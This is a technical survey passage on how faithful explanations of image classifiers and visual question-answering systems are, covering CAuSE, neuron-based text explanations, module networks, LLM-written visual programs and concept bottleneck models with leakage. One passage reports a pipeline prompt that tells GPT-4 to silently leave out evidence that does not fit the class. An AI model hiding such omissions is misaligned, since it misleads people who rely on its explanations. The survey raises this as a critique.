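TEXTER and FaithTrace normally choose from 130 phrases for each prediction. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of them from the name of the predicted class, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, writes the other 30 from the photograph and the class name. The prompts call for background and setting as well as parts of the object, so the list can include phrases like "wetland habitat".

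Both models are given the predicted class and list phrases that would help a person recognise it. If a classifier relies on a photographer's watermark or a compression artefact, the list will probably not include it. The methods then return the best of the listed phrases, which may still sound convincing. In the TEXTER paper, Yamauchi and colleagues suggest treating uniformly low similarity scores as a warning that the list is inadequate. They also attribute FaithTrace's remaining negative scores to gaps in the list. But a positive score doesn't show that the list is complete, since a minor reason can have a positive influence even when the main one is missing.

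Some entries could not have been the reason for the classifier's prediction. For a photograph of a bullfrog, Text-To-Concept chose "Distinctive ribbit sound", though the classifier had learned only from images.

### Training an explainer with swapped activations

*CAuSE* again uses free text and training on explanations, but adds a constraint from the classifier. It explains classifiers that process an image and a text together, such as one that decides whether a meme is offensive. The classifier combines both inputs into a vector $c$ and computes the label from it. The explainer converts $c$ into the first input of GPT-2, which writes the explanation. During training, another network compresses GPT-2's output into a vector the size of $c$, and a copy of the classifier's final part predicts the label from this vector.

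Four terms make up the training loss. One rewards GPT-2 for imitating the example explanations, another rewards the copy for predicting the classifier's label, and a third keeps the copy's weights close to the original's. The last term uses interchange interventions, in which the researchers swap internal states between two inputs:

1. They run the classifier on one input and record the activations of a random fifth of the neurons in its final part.
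2. They run it on a second input, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded values.
3. They do the same in the copy, using the copy's own recorded values.
4. They penalise any difference between the two resulting outputs.

In the paper's toy example, the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20 to three labels after the swap, and the copy assigns 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

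$$\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = 0.56\ln\frac{0.56}{0.36}+0.24\ln\frac{0.24}{0.33}+0.20\ln\frac{0.20}{0.31}\approx 0.083.$$

(The paper gives 0.036 because it uses base-10 logarithms.) Two networks can agree on every ordinary input and still react differently to such a swap, so this term requires more than matching labels.

The researchers tested four classifiers on e-SNLI-VE, VQA-X and Hateful Memes, a dataset of memes labeled for offensiveness. The memes had no human explanations, so GPT-4o wrote the explanations used for training.

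To measure faithfulness, the researchers shift the vector $c$ until the classifier changes its label, then check whether the explainer's label changes in the same way. They combine this agreement with the share of cases in which the explainer produces a usable label. Compared with reduced versions of itself, the full system had the best combined score in 10 of 12 pairings of classifier and dataset. On VQA-X with the classifier VisualBERT, it scored 40.2, against 9.9 without the interchange and weight-matching terms and 11.4 when GPT-2 only imitated the examples.

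This measure ignores the stated reason, so an explainer could pass, as with LAS, by writing a stock reason for each label. Training has a similar gap, because the copy of the classifier receives the scores that GPT-2 gives to every word in its vocabulary, added up over the whole sentence, rather than the finished sentence. Information about $c$ can therefore reach the copy through the scores of words that never appear in the explanation. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that $c$ passes through the language model unchanged, which the researchers prove only for an idealised case with two neurons. Even in that case, the sentence could give a false reason.

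One example shows why the method is still attractive. A classifier answered "yes" to the question "Is a storm going on?" The version trained only by imitation mentioned the sky above the clouds, while the full system wrote "yes because it is black and white". The researchers suggest that the classifier may have relied on the lack of colour. They could have tested this with a coloured version of the photograph.

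In a separate comparison, they gave a multimodal model the words and image regions that most influenced VisualBERT, according to the attribution method LIME. They then asked the model to rank three explanations by how well each reflected these influences. The full system averaged 1.01 to 1.15 on the three datasets, where 1 means a tie. This test does consider an explanation's content, and it shows a small advantage for the full system.

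### A sentence built from influential neurons

The pipeline in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* traces the predicted score backwards through the network with layer-wise relevance propagation and selects the ten neurons that contributed most. MILAN then names each neuron by describing the training images that activate it most. The system adds the parts of the picture where each neuron was active, and GPT-4 turns the list into a short text. For a photograph labelled "lakeside", the text cites water in the lower half, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, and walkways at the bottom left. The pipeline needs no trained map between feature spaces and no list of phrases for each class.

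The researchers tested the pipeline on ImageNet with a small ResNet-18 that classified only 41.4% of photographs correctly. They compared it with NLX-GPT and an older captioning system, neither of which has access to the ResNet's neurons. People read each explanation and covered the parts of the photograph it gave as reasons, up to half of the photograph's area. Covering these parts changed the predicted class in 88% of cases for the pipeline's explanations, 60% for NLX-GPT's and 50% for the captioning system's. The pipeline's explanations are longer and name more locations, so people may have covered more of the photograph. Covering random areas of equal size would show how much that mattered.

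In another test, people read an explanation and chose up to five neurons from a list labelled with MILAN's names. The researchers then switched those neurons off. The predicted class changed in 66% of cases with the pipeline's explanations and in about 20% with those of each competing method. This test is stronger evidence than similarity scores because it intervenes in the network itself. It also favours the pipeline, because the pipeline's explanations are based on the same names that appear in the list. A reader who finds "circular, round objects" in the text can look for a neuron with that name.

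The pipeline's vocabulary is limited by the quality of MILAN's names, and a neuron may respond to things its name doesn't cover. The most serious weakness is that the prompt instructs GPT-4 to leave out detected objects that don't fit the class and never to mention that it has done so. The prompt's example is a "dentist" prediction supported by a neuron for "animal heads". If the classifier had used animal heads to recognise dentists, a faithful explanation would have to report it, but these instructions would remove it. When people checked the texts against the lists of neurons, they found invented information in 8% and important omissions in 44%. The researchers expected omissions because they had asked for a readable summary.

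## Module networks and visual programs

Researchers who put a fixed classifier's features into words are limited to the features it learned. In the explicit approach, they first choose the steps of the computation and then build a network that has to follow them. Module networks were the first full version of this approach for VQA. They turn each question into a layout, a plan for connecting small networks called modules. These modules pass attention maps to one another until the last one produces an answer.

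### One question, three modules

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, use the question "how many objects are right of the blue object?" as an example. A possible layout for it is

`Answer['how many'](Transform['right'](Find['blue']()))`

which runs from the inside out. Suppose the picture shows, from left to right, a red sphere, a blue cube, a green cylinder and a grey cube.

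1. Find receives the image features and the word "blue". It computes an attention map that should have high weights on the blue cube and low weights elsewhere.
2. Transform receives this map and the word "right". It computes a new map, which should have high weights on the cylinder and the grey cube.
3. Answer receives the second map and the words "how many". It computes a score for every possible answer, and "2" should score highest.

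Other modules take two maps. The And module keeps the regions that both maps select, and the Compare module answers questions such as whether two objects are the same size.

Each module is a short formula. Let $x$ be the image features, $c$ a list of numbers that represents the module's words, and $a$ the incoming map. The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry, the sums run over all positions in the image, and $\text{conv}_1$, $\text{conv}_2$ and each $W$ are learned:

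$$\text{Find:}\quad a_{\text{out}} = \text{conv}_2\big(\text{conv}_1(x)\odot Wc\big)$$

$$\text{Transform:}\quad a_{\text{out}} = \text{conv}_2\Big(\text{conv}_1(x)\odot W_1\textstyle\sum(a\odot x)\odot W_2c\Big)$$

$$\text{Answer:}\quad y = W_1^{T}\Big(W_2\textstyle\sum(a\odot x)\odot W_3c\Big)$$

Find compares the features at each position with the word. Transform also uses $\sum(a\odot x)$, which summarises the features selected by the incoming map. In an earlier version of the system, the image features include each position's coordinates, so this summary can give Transform the blue cube's location.

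The user sees the same maps that the modules used, so if Transform's map mistakenly highlights the red sphere, the user can see at which step the count went wrong. PJ-X, by contrast, computes the map it displays only after choosing its answer.

### From parsed questions to learned layouts

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) introduced module networks in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*. They used an off-the-shelf grammar parser to reduce each question to an expression, then applied fixed rules to turn the expression into a layout of modules. For example, "what color is the truck" became color(truck), which produced a module that locates the truck followed by one that names its colour. The parser often failed on harder questions. It reduced "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?", for instance, to be(people, likely).

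On SHAPES, a set of yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes, the module network answered 90.6% of questions correctly. A conventional network scored 65.3%, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 63.0%. The photographs in the VQA dataset were much harder. The modules alone scored 42.7%, below the 48.8% of an LSTM given only the question. Andreas and colleagues therefore averaged the modules' prediction with that of a similar LSTM, which raised accuracy to 54.8%. They explain that "brown" is a reasonable guess for the colour of a bear even when the image features are poor. The final answer can therefore come from the question alone, and the attention maps wouldn't show this.

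*Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, which followed in 2016, added a learned layout predictor, but the predictor still chose among a few candidates from a parser. N2NMN, the system in *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017), no longer needs a parser to answer questions. Its recurrent network reads the question and writes the layout one module name at a time. For each module, the network also computes attention weights over the words of the question, so that Find can receive mostly "blue" and Transform mostly "right".

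Choosing a module is a discrete step, like sampling a word in the bird-sentence generator, so N2NMN samples layouts and learns from them with the same kind of reinforcement learning. This works poorly early in training, because even a sensible layout gives bad answers while its modules are untrained.

Hu and colleagues got around this with expert layouts. They used CLEVR, a dataset of questions about computer-generated scenes of simple solids. Each question comes with the program that generated it. Hand-written rules convert each program into an expert layout, and N2NMN first learns to copy these layouts. It reached 78.9% accuracy this way, and 83.7% after further training with reinforcement learning. Without expert layouts, it reached 69.0%.

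### Soft layouts and a memory stack

Most questions about photographs don't come with a program, so needing expert layouts is a serious restriction. The 2018 system, Stack-NMN, removes this requirement by running every module at every step and taking a weighted average of the results. A controller network uses the question to give each module $m$ a weight $w_m^{(t)}$ at step $t$, and the weights at each step add up to one.

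The modules need somewhere to keep their maps, because Find takes no map as input, Transform takes one and Compare takes two. Stack-NMN stores them in a stack, which works like a pile of plates. Find puts a map on top. Transform removes the top map and puts back a new one, while Compare removes two maps and uses them to compute an answer. If $A_m^{(t)}$ is the stack that module $m$ would leave behind, the stack for the next step is

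$$A^{(t+1)}=\sum_m w_m^{(t)}A_m^{(t)}.$$

(The system also averages the position of the top of the stack, then sharpens it so that it stays close to a single level.) The final scores add up the outputs of Answer and Compare over all steps, again using the weights:

$$y=\sum_t\;\sum_{m\,\in\,\{\text{Answer},\,\text{Compare}\}} w_m^{(t)}\,y_m^{(t)}.$$

In an invented example, the controller gives Transform a weight of 0.6 and Find a weight of 0.4 at the second step of the blue-object question. Transform puts 0.9 on the green cylinder and Find puts 0.1, so the averaged map has $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=0.58$ there. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would raise this to 0.66. If more attention on the cylinder improves the answer, the loss falls as Transform's weight rises, and ordinary training can follow this derivative to adjust the controller and the modules together. N2NMN gets much less information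 from each attempt, because its training signal is only how well the one sampled layout performed.

The effect on CLEVR was large. The table includes two other modular systems, PG+EE and TbD, which use more specialised modules, such as separate ones for finding colours and shapes.

| System | Accuracy with expert layouts | Accuracy without expert layouts |
|---|---|---|
| N2NMN | 83.7% | 69.0% |
| PG+EE | 96.9% | training fails |
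| TbD | 99.1% | not possible |
| Stack-NMN | 96.5% | 93.0% |

Stack-NMN had only a small advantage over N2NMN on real photographs. On the first version of the VQA dataset, it scored 65.5% without expert layouts and 66.0% with them, compared with N2NMN's 64.9%. Hu and colleagues note that questions in this dataset depend more on recognising things than on combining steps.

### The human study

Researchers had often called module networks interpretable, but Hu and colleagues found no study that had tested this with people. They ran their own, which Darrell later cited, comparing Stack-NMN with MAC. MAC also works in several steps and computes attention over the words and the image at each step, but it uses the same unit every time, so its steps have no names.

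In the first part, online workers saw 200 examples from each model, with the attention at each step and the final answer. They rated how clear the model's reasoning was, from 1 ("unclear") to 4 ("clear"). The second part used 100 examples that each model got right and 100 that it got wrong. Workers saw the steps without the answer and judged whether the model had answered correctly, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

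| Model | CLEVR accuracy | Mean clarity | Success or failure judged correctly (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN with expert layouts | 96.5% | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 |
| Stack-NMN without expert layouts | 93.0% | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 |
| MAC | 98.9% | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 |

People clearly found the named steps easier to follow. Length may explain part of the difference, since MAC always took 12 steps and Stack-NMN took fewer on average. The evidence that people also understood Stack-NMN better is weaker. They did reliably better than chance only with the version without expert layouts, and its lead over MAC is within the margin of error.

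People rated the version trained on expert layouts clearest, but they predicted its failures worst. Hu and colleagues suspect that it copies an intuitive layout that may not reflect how it solves the problem. If so, training on expert layouts makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful. The intervals for the two versions overlap, so the difference could also be due to chance.

Another reason for caution is that the display the workers saw names only the module with the highest weight at each step, although all the others also run and contribute to the average. This usually makes little difference, because the trained controller puts over 98% of the weight on one module on average, and over 99.99% if it learned from expert layouts. When Hu and colleagues kept only the top module at each step, accuracy fell to 90.0% without expert layouts and 94.8% with them. They regard this as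 a small loss for a system trained with soft weights, but it means that correct answers to a few per cent of questions depended on modules the display leaves out.

### Whether a module does what its name says

Each module in these systems learns its behaviour from whether the final answers are right, so training doesn't force the module labelled Find to locate things. Andreas and colleagues call their module labels "a notational convenience" and stress that they don't set a module up as, say, a cat recogniser. They inspected some attention maps and found that the modules behaved as expected.

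*Learning to Reason* shows an exception. In one CLEVR question, a Find module has to locate a red metallic object so that the next module can look to its right, but Find also attends to the word "right". Hu and colleagues suggest that this lets it concentrate on the left half of the picture, since an object at the right edge would have little to its right. The shortcut is sensible, but a user who reads "Find" would expect the module to mark every red metallic object.

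Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how common such departures are. They used NLVR2, a task in which a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. For "All the dogs are black", the layout counts the results of `find[dogs]` and of `filter[black](find[dogs])`, then checks whether the counts are equal. One of their networks correctly judged such a sentence false, but its Find module had missed one of the dogs. They attribute this to Find doing some of the filtering meant for the Filter module.

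Their networks receive the correct layout for every sentence, so any error comes from the modules. An object detector proposes boxes, and each module gives every box a probability. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should select. A box counts as selected if its probability is above 0.5, and it matches an expert's box if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. Precision is the share of selected boxes that match, recall is the share of the experts' boxes that the module selected, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean. For example, if Find should select two dogs but selects only one, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

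The most flexible network scored an average F1 of 0.11, although a perfect choice among the detector's boxes would have scored 0.89. The main cause of the low score was its Count module, which received image features as well as probabilities and so could find and filter objects itself. In one example, it counted three objects correctly even though Find had given most boxes meaningless probabilities. Stack-NMN's Answer module also receives image features, so it could do the same.

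Subramanian and colleagues tried several remedies. They replaced the Count module with a plain sum of the probabilities, and then with a small network that discounts overlapping and improbable boxes but has no access to the image features. Their networks build on LXMERT, which mixes information between words, so the representation of "llamas" can also carry "eating". In one picture, Find selected none of the llamas, apparently because none were eating. To prevent this, the researchers hid the rest of the sentence from each module. Finally, they pretrained Find and Filter on simple questions from another dataset, with labelled boxes.

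| Version | Accuracy | F1, all modules | F1, Find | F1, Relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, without modules | 71.7% | – | – | – |
| Count with image features | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Count as a plain sum | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Count that discounts overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| The same, with other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| The same, with labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
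| The same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

The best version was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the most flexible one. Its F1 score was more than four times as high, but still only about half the maximum possible with the detector's boxes. Relocate, which moves from one object to a related one, didn't improve. It usually has to pick out small things, such as a tongue or spots, which are hard to mark with a box.

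A module with a low score may be doing the right job badly rather than doing a different job. The average score was 0.71 in the runs for `find[dogs]` but 0.05 for safety pins, and many of the safety pin errors may just be poor recognition of a rare object. In either case, users can't rely on the step's name to predict its output. More pictures of safety pins could help with recognition, but a module that has taken over another's job needs a change in the design or the training signal.

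Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether faithful modules, meaning ones that do their own jobs, cope better with new kinds of sentences, with mixed results. On NLVR2, the least faithful network tended to do best. On a set of questions about text, they trained a network on questions about maxima and tested it on questions about minima. Extra training on the modules' outputs raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3.

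### Programs written by language models

Large language models made it possible to avoid both expert layouts and drifting modules. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) presents VisProg, which uses the language model GPT-3 to write a short program for each question. The prompt contains a few questions with hand-written programs, which GPT-3 follows as examples. The programs it writes can call 20 modules, including existing vision models and ordinary functions for cropping and counting. VisProg uses all of these parts without training them for the task.

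To answer the question "Is the vehicle in the top of the image?", the program crops the top of the image, locates vehicles there, counts the boxes and returns "yes" if there is at least one. An interpreter runs the program line by line and combines the intermediate results into a visual summary for the user.

GPT-3 writes the program without access to the image, so unlike NLX-GPT, it can't fit the steps to an answer it already has. The answer also depends on the program's output, so editing a line can change the answer.

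Gupta and Kembhavi read the summaries for about 100 examples per task to find the errors. On GQA, a dataset of multi-step questions about photographs, the program itself was wrong in 16% of cases. In two other tasks, they used the summaries to reword failed instructions, for example replacing "item" with "kitchen appliance". This raised the F1 score for labelling objects from 63.7 to 75.7, and the share of correct image edits from 59.8% to 66.4%. Some of the gain might have come from rewording alone, but the summaries were at least accurate enough to help people correct mistakes.

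In *ViperGPT*, Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) give a question and a list of available functions to Codex, a language model trained on code, which writes an ordinary Python program to answer the question. When asked how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair, the program calls `find` for muffins and for children, gets eight boxes and two boxes, and divides eight by two. Surís and colleagues cite the finding that jointly trained modules don't stick to their intended tasks, and claim that their own design "guarantees faithfulness by construction".

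That claim is right about the program's steps. The Python interpreter actually divides the number of muffin boxes by the number of child boxes. Codex's program also calls vision models that other researchers had already trained, each for its own task, so nothing trains `find` to do another step's job.

The guarantee does not cover what happens inside each function call. GLIP, the detector that `find` uses, is an ordinary deep network. If it recognised grebes by the water around them, `find("grebe")` would return the right boxes, but the program would not show that GLIP had relied on the water. Some calls also handle a much larger part of the task than others. In one example, the system has to choose what a boy in a video does after he drops some sparklers. The program picks a later frame, which a vision model describes as "a child running with fire in his hands", and passes this description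 to GPT-3, which chooses "pick it up". The program shows what GPT-3 received but not how it reached the answer. A program could even pass the whole question to a single vision model, and it would still be perfectly faithful in this sense while explaining nothing about how the model reached its answer.

The program also does not show why the language model wrote it that way. Suppose Codex is asked for the car in the correct lane. If a comment mentions the United States, it writes a program that selects cars on the right of the picture. If the comment mentions the United Kingdom, the program selects cars on the left. Without the comment, Codex would have to assume one of the two countries, and a reader could see the assumption in the code but not where it came from. The language model that chooses the program is also a far larger network than the layout predictors of 2017.

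### Accuracy compared with direct answers

VisProg allows an unusually clean comparison between running a program and answering directly, because ViLT, the model it uses to answer simple questions about parts of the picture, can also answer the original question. On a sample of GQA questions, ViLT alone was right 47.8% of the time. VisProg reached 48.2% with randomly chosen examples in its prompt and 50.0% with a hand-picked set. Its best result, 50.5%, came from a majority vote over five runs with different prompts, so no single program accounts for those answers. On NLVR2, VisProg reached 62.4%, far below the 76.3% of a version of ViLT trained for that task.

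Surís and colleagues found a similar pattern with ViperGPT.

| Task | ViperGPT | Best other system without task training | Best system with task training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA: multi-step questions | 48.1% | 44.7% | 72.1% |
| RefCOCO: locating a described object | 72.0% | 58.6% | 94.0% |
| OK-VQA: questions needing outside knowledge | 51.9% | 50.6% | 58.8% |
| NExT-QA: questions about videos | 60.0% | – | 63.1% |

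Splitting a task into steps therefore helped models that had no training for it, but it didn't make up for the missing training, except on a harder subset of the video questions, where ViperGPT beat the trained systems. These figures are from 2023, and both the language models that write programs and the models that answer directly have improved a great deal since. When both kinds of system were trained for the task, their results were close. On CLEVR, MAC's 98.9% falls between Stack-NMN's 96.5% and TbD's 99.1%, and on NLVR2, LXMERT was half a percentage point ahead of the most accurate module network.

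Surís and colleagues also measured how much each function matters by replacing its output with an uninformative default and rerunning the same programs. For instance, `find` would always return the whole picture. On RefCOCO, disabling the vision models and disabling the Python operations reduced performance by similar amounts. This method intervenes on the real computation, which is hard to do in a network without separable parts.

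### Successors from 2025 and 2026

The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) summarises the principle behind VisProg and ViperGPT: "the generated program itself becomes the explanation of the reasoning process". Later systems depart from this principle in different ways.

Some systems give the language model more freedom. *PyVision* (2025) drops the fixed set of functions and has the model write its own tools for each question, which is similar to how other models call cropping tools while they reason. The code can still be inspected, but it may be harder to read. *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026) argues that general-purpose Python often hides coordinates in variables and loops, so a reader can't easily connect the code with the layout of the picture. It uses SVG instead, a drawing format in which the positions and sizes of shapes appear directly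 in the text.

In other systems, the program does not produce the final answer. *pySpatial* (2026) has a language model write programs that call tools for three-dimensional scenes. The paper stresses that researchers can inspect, debug and modify these programs, but running them yields an intermediate output. Similarly, the "perception programs" in *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) convert the output of vision tools into structured cues for a model to reason about. A model that writes the answer after reading a program's result can misread or ignore that result. The program therefore shows what information the model had available, but only a further test can establish that the model used it.

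Researchers have also started training these systems again. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) builds on VisProg and uses the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write the programs. Training starts with programs that call a vision model once and progresses to programs with up to four calls. Such training may raise accuracy. But if it adjusts the vision models to make final answers right without checking their intermediate outputs, `find` could stop performing the operation it is named for, as happened with the modules on NLVR2.

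*VisualCoding* (2026) ties the answer more closely to the program. It uses labelled examples to refine one program for a whole family of tasks, then freezes it. When the program produces a valid output for a question within its scope, that output is the answer. People can examine and test this single program before anyone relies on it, whereas VisProg writes a new program for every question, which users have to read each time. A frozen program can still contain a rule that works on the labelled examples for the wrong reason, but the rule is written down, so a reader can look for it.

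## Classifiers that decide through named concepts

Unlike a VQA system, a classifier always answers the same question, so its designers can choose one readable step for every picture. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used a list of scores for named concepts as that step. One network maps the image to the scores, and a second, much smaller network computes the class from the scores alone. Some earlier classifiers for faces and animals had worked this way, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed how to turn an end-to-end network into a bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one number per concept and adding a loss that pushes each number towards the concept's label.

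### One bird and three concepts

In their bird classifier, the second network is a single linear layer. If $\hat c_j$ is the score for concept $j$ and $W_{yj}$ is the weight that connects this concept to class $y$, the class score is

$$s_y = b_y + \sum_j W_{yj}\,\hat c_j,$$

where $b_y$ is a constant. Concept $j$ contributes $W_{yj}\,\hat c_j$ to the total.

Suppose a photograph shows a western grebe with its eye in shadow. The classifier has three concepts and two classes, and both constants are zero.

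| Concept | Score | Weight for grebe | Contribution to grebe | Weight for albatross | Contribution to albatross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red eye | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Long neck | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Hooked beak | 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Total | | | 0.4 | | 1.1 |

The classifier predicts "albatross", mainly because of the score for a hooked beak. A birdwatcher who can see that the beak is straight can set that score to 0. The total for the grebe then rises to 1.8, the total for the albatross falls to −1.0, and the prediction changes to "grebe". Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. Editing PJ-X's explanation would not change its answer, because PJ-X generates the explanation after the answer.

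The same arithmetic supports a counterfactual explanation. If the score for "hooked beak" had been 0, the classifier would have predicted "grebe". Koh and colleagues stress that such statements are about a value inside the model. They don't show how the classifier would label a photograph of a bird with a different beak.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues used the CUB dataset, which contains the photographs used for the 2016 bird-sentence generator, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Because the attribute labels were noisy, they replaced each bird's labels with the majority vote for its species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as having black wings, even one whose wings are out of view.

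They compared three ways of training:

- **Independent:** The first network learns to predict the concepts, and the second learns to predict the species from the true concept labels. They meet only at test time.
- **Sequential:** The first network learns the concepts, and the second then learns from the first one's predicted scores.
- **Joint:** Both networks learn together by minimising $L_Y + \lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}$, where $L_Y$ is the loss for the species, $L_{C_j}$ is the loss for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

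| Model | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Standard network | 82.5% | 90.7% |

(The standard network has no concept scores, so Koh and colleagues trained a linear layer to recover the concepts from its activations.)

Joint training lets the species loss change the concept scores. This closes most of the gap to the standard network, but it later turned out to be a problem.

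To simulate an expert correcting the model, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with their true values, but only for attributes visible in the photograph. Species accuracy rose substantially after several corrections. The independent model benefited most, probably because its final layer had been trained on true values. A second task was to grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But corrections made the grades slightly worse when a joint model had been trained with too little weight on the concepts.

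Koh and colleagues also tested whether a bottleneck makes a classifier less dependent on backgrounds. They cut out the birds and pasted them onto new scenes. Each species appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind at test time. The standard network's accuracy was 37.3%, while the bottleneck models reached 50.4% to 51.8%. Several species share each concept, so in training the concept appears against several backgrounds and is less closely tied to any of them. However, the bottleneck models had identified 76% to 80% of the original photographs correctly, so the background must still have affected their concept scores.

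### Concepts without human labels

Few datasets have labels for 112 attributes. Label-free bottlenecks (LF-CBM), which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, get their concepts from GPT-3, which lists phrases describing what each class looks like. CLIP then scores how well each phrase fits each training photograph, and a linear map learns to predict these scores from a classifier's features. The method resembles Text-To-Concept, except that LF-CBM computes the class from the phrase scores. LaBo, also from 2023, selects a subset of phrases written by a language model and uses CLIP's similarity scores directly.

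These methods made bottlenecks possible for datasets as large as ImageNet, but a language model that has not seen the data may choose poor concepts. *V2C-CBM* (2025) criticises such concepts as often wordy and impossible to see. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found "loud music" and "location" among LF-CBM's concepts.

More recent methods discover the concepts first and name them afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network TEXTER uses to separate mixed features, on CLIP's image features. If $a$ is the feature vector, $h$ the longer list that replaces it, and $\hat a$ the reconstruction of $a$ from $h$, a common training loss is

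$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1.$$

The first term preserves the information in the features, and the second keeps most entries of $h$ at zero, so that each active entry is more likely to represent one thing. The method names each entry with the closest word in CLIP's text space and trains a linear classifier on the entries.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, extended this idea to classifiers other than CLIP. Their system, M-CBM, works in four steps:

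1. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the features of an existing classifier and discards entries that are almost never active.
2. For each remaining entry, GPT-4.1 compares ten images that strongly activate it with ten that don't, and proposes a name. It may not use the name of a class.
3. GPT-4.1 marks the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images.
4. A new bottleneck layer learns from these marks, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from the bottleneck.

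De Santis and colleagues include the third step because a name is only a hypothesis about what an entry detects. The bottleneck layer therefore learns the concept as GPT-4.1 recognises it, which may differ from what the original classifier detected. M-CBM explains its own decisions and only approximates those of the original classifier. For the bird data it used 278 concepts, and naming and marking each one cost about $0.16.

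*Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a similar pipeline with CLIP and has a language model discard concepts that describe the background. Deleting open water, for example, leaves the final layer without a score for it and so changes the classifier itself, whereas omitting it from an explanation of a fixed classifier would not. Water could still affect the prediction by influencing another concept's score.

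### How a score can carry more than its name

Researchers call this problem leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In inter-concept leakage, the score for one concept carries information about another that the true labels would not provide. In task leakage, a predicted concept $\hat C_i$ carries more information about the class $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does:

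$$I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

For example, suppose a model gives "red eye" a score of about 0.95 for red-eyed birds on open water and 0.75 for those on grass. Both scores correctly count as "yes", but the final layer receives the exact numbers and can use the difference to separate grebes from cowbirds. A user would see that "red eye" contributed to the answer and have no reason to suspect that the water did too.

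In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models for the X-ray task with only one concept in the bottleneck and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. Jointly trained models had lower error than this predictor for each of the ten concepts. For the tenth, the joint model's error was 0.44 and the predictor's was 0.80. The joint model's single score must therefore have contained more information than the concept it was named after. Sequentially trained models had errors much closer to the predictor's, and Margeloiu and colleagues attributed the extra information to joint training.

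But sequential training doesn't prevent leakage either. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed every four and five from the data and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every remaining digit, so their true values could not help to tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network, trained afterwards on the two scores, classified 69% of the digits correctly as odd or even, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores were probabilities, which contain more information than a yes or no because they also depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between the two. Here that distance carried some information about the digit's shape.

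Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues built a toy task in which the answer is "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts are true. A joint model with scores for only two of the concepts should sometimes be unable to determine the answer, but it reached an AUC of 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached only 0.875. Adding an unlabelled score to the bottleneck to hold the missing information didn't help, because the extra score didn't reliably align with the missing concept.

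### Random words and random scores

If concept names explain how a model classifies, meaningless names should make it less accurate. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea in *Waffling around for Performance* with CLIP, which can classify a photograph by comparing it with short texts. GPT-3's descriptions, such as "waffle, which has a round shape", raised CLIP's average accuracy on eight datasets from 57.34% to 58.56%. Replacing the descriptions with random words and characters gave 58.57%. With two other versions of CLIP, the real descriptions did better than the random text by 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

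Roth and colleagues showed that most of the small gain from descriptions came from averaging over many versions of a text, whatever the texts meant. This result is sometimes overstated. The texts always included the class name, which accounted for most of the accuracy, and CLIP has no bottleneck.

Srivastava and colleagues provide more direct evidence about bottlenecks. They proved that a final layer can classify well from concept scores that are random mixtures of the image features. Suppose the classifier has $d$ features and the bottleneck computes $k$ random weighted sums of them. If $w$ holds the weights of any linear classifier on the original features, a linear layer on the random sums can imitate it with an expected squared error of at most

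$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{for } k<d,$$

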